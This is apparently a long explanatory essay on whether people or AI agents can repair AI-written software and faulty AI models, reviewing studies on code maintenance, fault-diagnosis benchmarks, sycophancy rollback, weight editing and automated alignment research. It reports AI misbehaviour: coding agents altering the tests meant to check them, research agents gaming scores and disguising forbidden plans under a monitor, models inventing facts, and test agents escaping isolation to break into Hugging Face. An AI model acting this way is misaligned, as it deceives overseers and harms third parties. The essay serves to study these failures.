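People made about 83% of the later changes to files written by AI agents, which suggests that people can work on code a machine wrote. But only 181 of the 1,543 changes fixed bugs, and the 83% covers changes of every kind, so it does not measure people's share of the repairs.

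The agents' files also received about half as many commits in their first month as the files that people had created. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the code may be stable, that developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand, or that the projects may hardly use it. Avoidance would support the repair claim, since Rosenberg described users who adapt to a system's quirks because they cannot change it, but commit counts cannot distinguish avoidance from the other two explanations.

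The 83% is probably too high, because Sawada and colleagues credited a change to an agent only if it came from a known agent account. If a programmer asks an assistant for a fix and commits it under her own name, the fix counts as human work. Sawada and colleagues also left out OpenAI's agent Codex, whose name does not appear on its commits.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code, rather than files, in 182 public repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. For each line later changed or removed, it identified which commit did it and why. Overall, later commits changed agents' lines at a rate 11% higher than people's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher, so there may be no difference.

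Lines of code written by AI agents were corrected at a 49% higher rate than lines written by people, and most of the extra corrections were bug fixes. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed about 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The agents' commits also introduced about one and a half times as many serious security warnings per line as people's. Agents' code therefore seems to need more repair, although few lines of either kind needed a bug fix in their first six months.

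This conflicts with Sawada and colleagues' table, in which the agents' files had fewer bug fixes. Sawada and colleagues looked only at newly created files, whereas Xia and Miller included lines that agents added to existing files, where a mistake can break code that already worked. Xia and Miller also compared lines within the same repository and controlled for file type. It is reasonable to give their result more weight on this point, but the 49% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 5% to 112%.

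In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written, and people made the rest. Xia and Miller counted a commit as an agent's if it named an agent as co-author, which can include work that a person closely directed. They also measured fixes in lines, so one large fix counts for more than several small ones. The gap between their figure and Sawada and colleagues' 17% therefore doesn't show that agents are rapidly taking over repairs.

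The extra work falls partly on people. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a correction were about 8.6% higher. For each additional 10 percentage points of changes merged without review, the maintenance burden of agents' code relative to human code was about 6% higher. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, so this does not prove that reviews would have prevented the faults. If reviews would have prevented them, though, people could readily have found those faults.

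### Too much code to read

Code is now written so quickly that reviewers, who still have to read it, find it harder to keep up. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, cites a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, in which AI assistance cut the median time for adding a feature by 30.7%. The gain can be far larger when agents work in parallel, as they did on Bun.

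*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies one company under a "2x mandate" for AI-assisted work. The share of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting acceptance) with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

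Reviewers may have done more work even though the percentage fell. If the number of pull requests doubled from 100 to 200, reviews at those rates would rise from 89 to 136. The fall is also not evidence that people could not follow what the AI had written. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer between the first human review and merging, but they were just as likely to be merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* attributes the delay to a fixed supply of reviewers.

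AI can help people read code, too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But 89% also checked whether the AI's comments on a pull request were valid, which uses up some of the time saved. The survey provides no evidence that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. Developers with more to review may just be more inclined to try it.

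Some of the decline in human review may have little to do with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", contributors whose work shows strong signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written pull requests.

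### An operator who could not read her own program

Some operators lack the training to repair their software, even with time to study it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that a healthcare practice uses for notes, scheduling and payroll. Coding agents wrote it under the direction of an operator who had no formal training in software and could not have built it alone, so a week spent reading the code would not have helped her much.

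Before an agent wrote each feature, she approved a plan for it. A separate agent that had not seen the first one's conversation then reviewed the code. She tried the change herself on a private test copy of the platform, and it went live only if she approved it. The agents had no access to live data. When they fixed a bug, she had them look for similar ones elsewhere. She did not trust a test just because it passed, so she had old failures recreated to see whether the tests would catch them.

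This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The trouble came from things she could not see:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 checks out of 100 never ran and the other 80 passed, a score worked out this way would be 100%.
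- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The recovery manager on the imitation auction site made the same kind of mistake, but its needless restarts did little harm. The healthcare monitor could do more damage, and nothing stopped it from repeating the mistake.

Any competent programmer could have understood these failures, such as the backup monitor that watched the wrong event. The operator could not have found that fault by reading code, but she could have learned of it by asking someone to restore a backup, which requires no knowledge of the code. Her position resembles that of the lorry driver, who has a maintenance department to report to, except that her maintenance department consisted of the same kind of agents that had built the software. The reviewing agents came from the same family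 of models as the builder, so they may have shared its blind spots.

Ferris and Bonilla found that the operator exercised control mainly by deciding which lessons went into the project's rulebook and which changes went live. They also found that her accumulated checks covered 69 of 84 items from published security guidance, though they acknowledge that this does not establish that the platform was secure. The study covers only one case, and the operator had helped to create both the platform and the procedures for supervising it, so she may have described them too favourably.

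### Writing the program again

When code is this easy to produce, an operator might replace a faulty program instead of repairing it, by correcting the description of what it should do and having an AI model write a new one. Programmers have worked in a similar way since the 1950s, when FORTRAN began translating their instructions into machine code. Ferris and Bonilla note that as checking every machine instruction became impractical, engineers turned to other safeguards, such as standard test suites and, later, compilers they could prove correct. Programmers who find a bug today correct the source code and recompile it. They rarely look at the machine code, and hardly anyone regards this as a loss of control.

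The comparison has limits, which Ferris and Bonilla also point out. A coding agent has to guess what its instructions leave out, and it may change the tests meant to check its work. Two attempts from the same description may therefore produce different programs with different faults.

In *When Code Becomes Abundant*, Kohl and Carro (2026) think regeneration makes maintenance more dangerous. They imagine a financial firm whose AI rewrites its risk software every week until an error costs the firm $50 million. The firm can generate the software again, but it has overwritten the prompts and human decisions that shaped the version in use at the time, so nobody can explain why that version behaved as it did. The example is invented and the paper offers no data, but it does identify a real weakness of regeneration, which is a form of replacement. If the fault lay in the description used to generate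 the software, the next version may well have it too. However, the firm lost the explanation because it didn't keep records. An investigator with the old code, the prompts and a record of who approved what could still look for the cause.

### Testing whether AI models can diagnose faults

The other half of the repair claim is that machines can do the job. A root-cause benchmark tests part of this by giving AI models faults whose causes are already known. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, built one in these steps:

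1. They set up two working online services on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. OnlineBoutique has 11 components and TrainTicket has 41.
2. They planted a fault and confirmed that it produced the expected symptom.
3. They recorded what 12 diagnostic tools, such as those that fetch error logs or settings, would return while the fault was present.
4. They gave each model a description of the symptom and let it use the tools for up to 20 steps.
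5. The model named the faulty component and the type of fault. It scored only if both were right.

Because the tools replay recorded answers, every model investigates exactly the same incident. The benchmark contains 754 cases and 57 types of fault.

In one case, OnlineBoutique's currency service cannot receive requests. A routing rule forwards them only to copies of the program that carry two labels, one naming the service and one marking the copy as ready for customers. The running copies lack the second label, so the rule matches none of them. To confirm this, an investigator has to see that the rule has no destinations, read which labels it requires, and check which labels the copies have. A model that skips the last check can still guess the right answer, so Wang and colleagues scored the evidence separately from the diagnosis.

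The table shows the share of cases in which each model got both the component and the fault type right.

| Model | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket | TrainTicket, hard faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
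| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The best scores, 0.78 and 0.68, are useful but well short of reliable. The right-hand column matters most for the repair claim. Six of the eleven models, including GPT-5, solved none of TrainTicket's hard faults. These were performance problems, such as network delays, which slowed many services at once while each component appeared healthy. People would most want a machine's help with this kind of fault in a complex system.

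GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the model stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it guessed from inconclusive evidence. In the other five, it established the cause by a valid route that the benchmark did not list.

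An engineer who receives the full chain of evidence for the currency fault can verify it in a minute. If she receives only the answer, she has to collect the evidence herself or accept the answer unchecked. The model's reasoning can also help her judge whether its answer is right. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 48,000 simulated failures and identified 16 common reasoning failures, some of which predict whether the final diagnosis will be correct.

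### Real incidents

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on real faults instead of planted ones. The researchers collected 950 incident reports that engineers had published about Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed any sentence that revealed the cause or the remedy, and asked the models to supply both.

The evaluation covered eight models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct and two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. For most of the evaluation, a program compared each answer's wording with that of the original report, which is a poor measure of whether a diagnosis is right. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. One model attributed the problem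 to a fault in the "backend service, API, or database", which could describe almost anything. Its answer scored well because it shared many words with the report.

Tran and colleagues also checked by hand the answers that three of the models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and the larger DeepSeek-R1) gave for 125 incidents. The models identified 26.4% of root causes and 25.87% of remedies correctly. Only seven of the 375 proposed causes matched the engineers' account precisely. GPT-4.1 got 49 remedies right but only 34 causes. A model can find the remedy without the cause when the remedy is simply to undo the latest change.

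These scores are low partly because the models saw only a title and a short summary of each incident and could not check logs or settings. A skilled engineer with the same information might not have done much better. CloudIR-Bench is weak evidence that AI models cannot diagnose real incidents, but it shows that some of them will give a confident explanation with almost no evidence. GPT-4.1 gave 91 wrong answers about causes. It invented facts in 36 of them and declined to answer for lack of evidence in only seven.

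Neither benchmark tested Claude Fable 5, which Sumner was using before its release, and more capable models would probably score higher. The benchmarks also don't test repair. Cloud-OpsBench ends with the diagnosis, and CloudIR-Bench requires a written remedy but doesn't apply it. Practical work provides better evidence on repair. The compiler errors fixed in Bun and the bug fixes in Xia and Miller's repositories show that agents can repair a lot of code, at least when a person or a test can tell whether they have succeeded.

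### Is the limit ability or time?

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show that machines can repair what people cannot, because someone has to know the correct answers to grade the results. Wang and colleagues knew the cause of every fault because they had planted it, and Tran and colleagues discarded reports that lacked either a cause or a remedy. To find a fault that only a machine could diagnose, researchers would have to start with incidents that capable engineers had investigated and given up on, have an AI model propose causes, and then confirm one of them by experiment. A handful of confirmed cases would be stronger evidence than any score on faults that people already understand.

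For now, lack of time is the main limit on people's ability to repair software. Reviewers who read AI-written code can comment on it and correct it, but companies produce more than their reviewers can read. Those companies largely control how much goes unread, since they could merge less or hire more reviewers. The healthcare operator lacked the ability to repair software, but other people had it. AI systems have the time, and they repair software well when a test shows whether the repair worked. But the models tested so far did worst on the faults that most resemble those in the repair claim.

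People who lack the time to read code can also lose the ability to repair it. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. When the same people had to extend the program without the agent, they lost most of their advantage. Weizenbaum worried about programs whose authors had left. If an agent writes a program and nobody reads it, there was never a human author to consult, and whoever has to repair it in an emergency will be the first person to try to understand it.

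## Can people find and fix a fault inside a trained AI model?

Even if nobody has read a program, its instructions are in a language that programmers know. A trained AI model has no equivalent text. Ordinary software runs it, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training rather than written by a person.

GPT-2 XL, a language model that is tiny by current standards, has 1.5 billion weights. Reading one per second without sleeping would take more than 47 years and teach the reader almost nothing. Each weight contributes to many answers and means nothing by itself, so when the model gives a wrong answer, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

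Researchers can still narrow the search. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model three times on each fact:

1. They ran it normally and recorded the signals inside it.
2. They scrambled the subject's name ("Space Needle") with random noise, which made the right answer less likely.
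3. They scrambled the name again but restored one recorded signal at a single point, to see how much of the right answer's probability came back.

Across 1,000 facts, scrambling cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one signal at the end of the subject's name, in a middle layer (one stage of the model's calculation), recovered 8.7 of those points. So the method identifies a place that matters, but it accounts for less than half of the effect.

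If a model starts giving bad answers, the cause may be in the software that runs it, in its weights, or in the training that produced the weights. An operator can often repair the model without knowing which of these is at fault.

### Rollback and added instructions

Rolling a model back to an earlier version is the repair that needs the least understanding. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous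 version, which took about 24 hours.

To write such an instruction, the operator must be able to describe the unwanted behaviour but need not explain it. The same is true of a filter, a separate program that blocks certain outputs. Both methods leave the weights unchanged, so the tendency remains and may still appear in the model's outputs. OpenAI claimed only that the new instructions reduced much of the harm. A filter would probably have done worse, because a flattering sentence contains no forbidden words.

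Four days after the rollback began, OpenAI still had only an "early assessment" of the cause. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

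This diagnosis concerns how OpenAI trained the model and does not identify any weights. It suggests what to do differently next time, but it would be laborious to confirm. Bisection cannot separate three changes that may have acted together, so all eight combinations would have to be compared, each with its own training run and a reliable test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's release process had no such test. The model looked good in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The weak point was that decision, because the testers had already noticed a sign of the fault that the measurements missed.

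Rollback also removes whatever the update improved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists repairs the company planned in addition to the rollback, including better training techniques, revised system prompts and more guardrails.

### Further training

If every available version has the fault, the operator can train the model a little more, which is called fine-tuning. The simplest way is to collect examples of good responses and have the training process adjust the weights until the model produces similar ones. The operator needs to know what good behaviour looks like and how to test for it, but doesn't need to know which weights to change.

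AI agents can now do much of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models with minimal human intervention. It made them less sycophantic, less politically biased and less vulnerable to some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training.

Fine-tuning is convenient, but it can alter many weights at once, so a change that improves one behaviour may damage another. Direct editing is an attempt to be more precise.

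### Editing the weights

Meng and colleagues treated one block of weights in a middle layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, stands for the subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying the block of weights W by k gives another list of numbers, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. To make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", the editor needs a new block W′ that turns k into a different list, v. The simplest formula for it is:

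W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current one. The rest of the formula applies that correction to the key k. (The symbol kᵀ means k written as a row, and kᵀk is the sum of the squares of its entries.)

Suppose W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns its input unchanged. The key k is (1, 1), and the editor wants the output v to be (3, 1).

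- The current output Wk is (1, 1), so the correction v − Wk is (2, 0).
- Multiplying the correction by kᵀ gives a block with the rows (2, 2) and (0, 0).
- Since kᵀk is 1 + 1 = 2, dividing by it leaves (1, 1) and (0, 0).
- Adding this to W gives W′, with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

The new block turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as intended. It still turns (1, −1) into (1, −1), because that key has no overlap with k. But the key (1, 0) does overlap with k, so its output changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). If (1, 0) stood for another building, the edit has also changed what the model stores about that building.

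The formula is a simplified form of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. ROME adds a term, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, that reduces interference with the other facts stored in the block. It finds v by repeatedly adjusting a list of numbers to make the model give the new answer. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time.

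*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues against treating a successful edit as proof that tracing had found where the model stored a fact. Success does not show that the chosen location was necessary or the best one, since an edit elsewhere might have worked as well or better. An editor can therefore repair a fact without having found where the model stored it.

Later studies found side effects, especially after many edits. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. A layer's output can vary in thousands of independent directions, far more in some than in others. In one layer of the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction was about 128 million times stronger than the weakest. An edit that shifts the output by 0.1 hardly matters in a direction whose usual size is 10. But where the usual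 size is 0.001, the same shift is a hundred times larger than the normal signal, and the distorted output passes to later layers.

Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry anything important, so their theory shows how damage could spread but does not prove that it does. Their experiments are more direct evidence, because methods that changed weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple way to correct outdated facts without changing the weights did better in every condition they tested. It kept the new facts in an external store, looked up the relevant ones and gave them to the model along with the question.

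The usual tests can also miss the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) studied conflicts between a model's memory and a document it has just received. In one experiment, he used a gentle form of fine-tuning to make 1,000 edits to a model, one after another. The model scored 62.75% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, both before and after the edits. But it became much worse at telling which documents to believe on questions about facts he had never edited. When he gave it a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

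Anand is the preprint's only author, and he deliberately made the document test harsh. The model did get measurably worse at predicting text after the edits, so a careful operator might have noticed a problem, but not from the exam score alone.

He also tried to locate the damage done by MEMIT, a method that edits several layers at once, in this case five. Applying the changes to any one layer alone had almost no effect, and undoing them in any one layer removed only about half the damage, so a search for a single faulty layer would have failed.

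In three of the five combinations of model and editing method that Anand tried, 1,000 edits reduced the MMLU score to the level of guessing. The model still scored well on the tests that editing researchers normally use, because it gave the new answer every time. One of the methods that failed was AlphaEdit, which was designed to protect unrelated knowledge. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, AlphaEdit was relatively stable while ROME and MEMIT did severe damage, but that study used a different model and, in one of its tests, no more than 50 edits. Evidently, a method's success on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

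Researchers may solve some of these problems. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that repeated edits gradually disrupt the strongest directions in the weights. Protecting those directions largely preserved the model's general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. This is good evidence that collapse is avoidable, but weaker evidence that the edited models are sound, because Anand's gentle edits also preserved general ability, at least on the exam.

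Editing also has a more basic limit. It works on a fact because the fact's subject supplies the key and the right answer supplies the value. Flattery has no particular subject or right answer, and it can appear in a reply about a poem, a business plan or a medical symptom.

### Training the model again

The operator can also discard the weights and train a new model. This doesn't require understanding the old weights, but unless someone knows what in the data or the reward signals produced the fault, the new model will probably learn it again. Retraining is also slow and expensive, and the new model may have faults the old one lacked, so operators have good reason to try other fixes first.

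### Three faults around the weights

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic investigated and found nothing wrong with the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the trouble to the software and settings used to run the models:

- **Routing:** from 5 August, a small share of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. The share was 0.8% until a routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August raised it. In the worst hour, two days later, it reached 16%.
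- **Configuration:** on 25 August, engineers installed a faulty setting on some servers. The models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious errors in code.
- **Compiler:** a change to the way Claude picks each next word exposed an old bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

The compiler bug took the most investigation. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they thought was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between steps of the calculation, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. That bug appeared only some of the time, depending on which operations ran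 before or after it and even on whether debugging tools were on.

The workaround was the kind of patch that Weizenbaum complained about, except that the engineers had written it themselves. They eventually wrote a small piece of code that reproduced the error, showed that the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent it to the compiler's developers. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

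Four weeks passed between the first fault and the first repair. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

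Both companies were describing their own mistakes and had an interest in appearing to have dealt with them. Anthropic's account is easier to believe in detail because it describes a mechanism that other engineers could reproduce. Its engineers took weeks to find the causes, whereas OpenAI repaired its model within days but could offer only a tentative explanation. The two problems looked much the same to users, who saw a familiar chatbot start giving worse answers.

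### AI agents that repair AI models

The strongest evidence that AI can repair AI comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An alignment failure is a way in which a model behaves contrary to what its developers intend. The study covered ten of them, each in a small model with between 2 and 7 billion weights. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the following steps:

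1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper explaining the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program, also running Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. Agents could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could read it.

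The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. If a model behaves well in 60% of test cases and training raises this to 90%, the method has closed 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of one gap and 40% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent gains nothing by fixing one test and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

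| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed by the best method | Ideas from human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | Making false statements under pressure | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 7 |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% | 4 |
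| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | 57% | None |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% | None |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | None |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 |

The leading method for each failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests. The agents made the least progress on sycophancy, the fault that forced OpenAI to withdraw a model update.

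For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas. Each researcher submitted a proposal, which the team implemented and tested. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had learned this after the first attempt would surely have changed something. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, saw the score each time and kept the best. That best score is partly luck, since the highest of 150 noisy measurements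 tends to be too high.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the human researchers 20%, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The first is the average of the best results from several runs, while the second is the average of all six human ideas. Anthropic says the best agent method did 20% better than the best human idea, which is a much smaller lead.

Even so, human researchers would find it hard to compete with the agents on cost. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the training chips, and they paid their researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

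The agents did not identify which weights caused a failure. Like a person who fine-tunes a model, they changed the training and tested the result. Most of their methods came from published research. On sycophancy, 98% followed one existing technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. People had chosen the failures and defined success. The study is strong evidence that agents can search for repairs faster than people, but it does not include a fault that people could not repair.

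Another experiment comes closer to a future in which models maintain one another. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired a version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a repairer need not be more capable than the system it repairs, at least when it has a good test to work with. However, the comparison used the same test that Sonnet 5 had been optimising for, which covered only the ten failures.

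### Errors that people would not notice

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that this kind of success will extend to the problems that matter most. Their argument does not assume that any agent is trying to deceive people.

Tasks without a clear standard of success are a particular concern when human judgement about them is also systematically flawed. It is easy to check whether a model scores higher on a benchmark, but deciding whether the results mean the model is safe to release requires judgement, and experts may agree on the wrong answer.

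Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-generated research could be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make and that reviewers may not think to look for. The volume of work puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Eventually, some arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

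The errors may also be correlated, because the agents share weights and training data. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rest on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and every study would miss the fault if it were false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. A reader who counts ten favourable studies could be badly overconfident even if the agents reported each study's uncertainty honestly.

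In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, checked the code and later searched the agents' records for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Opus 4.8 found no cheating in the methods reported as best. But a form of cheating that it did not recognise could have escaped all of these checks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that Opus 4.8 caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to show such attempts, but it warns that this may not be true of future models.

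Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch and that science usually corrects its mistakes through repeated attempts. They worry about a system so capable that its first serious failure could be catastrophic, leaving no chance to try again. ChatGPT's flattery was a recoverable failure, because OpenAI noticed the problem after release and restored the old model. Their argument is therefore strongest for failures that would do their damage before a model could be rolled back.

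### Confirming a repair that somebody else devised

As with a circuit, a repair to an AI model can be much easier to check than to find, provided there is a good test for the fault. Someone who would never have thought of a training method can still run the original and repaired models on cases that neither was trained on and count the failures. The agents' short papers also help, because a person can read what each agent did and why.

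Rare faults are harder to confirm. To be 95% sure that a fault occurs in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Even that may not be enough for a popular product. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would affect about 500 people a week.

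There may also be no test for a fault. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before its update, and Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Even when a test exists, a good score on the target behaviour does not rule out damage elsewhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. One of their three checks of general ability was MMLU, the exam on which Anand's edited model scored exactly as well as before.

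A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made this more likely. That is a sensible precaution, but it relies on another measurement that somebody has to trust.

Researchers could measure how often people approve a bad repair that they could not have devised. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that they find hard to judge but that experts already know the answers to, then seeing which review methods help. They also propose a contest in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. The errors the second team missed would show what kinds of faulty repair people are likely to accept.

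## Can people work out what went wrong when AI agents cause an incident?

The contest Bowkis and colleagues propose would use deliberately hidden errors. In July 2026, investigators had to understand a real incident, in which AI agents left behind more text than one person could read in a decade.

OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could attack software. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, though OpenAI had not instructed them to. For a week afterwards, neither company knew whose agents they were.

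### From 17,000 events to a timeline

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system flagged an attack by connecting several signals. The company then gave AI agents the full attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

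That estimate is plausible. An analyst who spent one minute on each event would need about 283 hours, or 35 eight-hour days, so ten analysts could finish in about four days. Working out how the events were connected would take longer. But Hugging Face's comparison implies that people could have done the work more slowly.

When Hugging Face published the first reconstruction on 16 July, it was still checking whether customers' data had been affected and did not know which AI model was behind the attack. It suggested either a commercial model whose safety training someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both guesses were wrong because Hugging Face did not have the evidence, which was in OpenAI's records.

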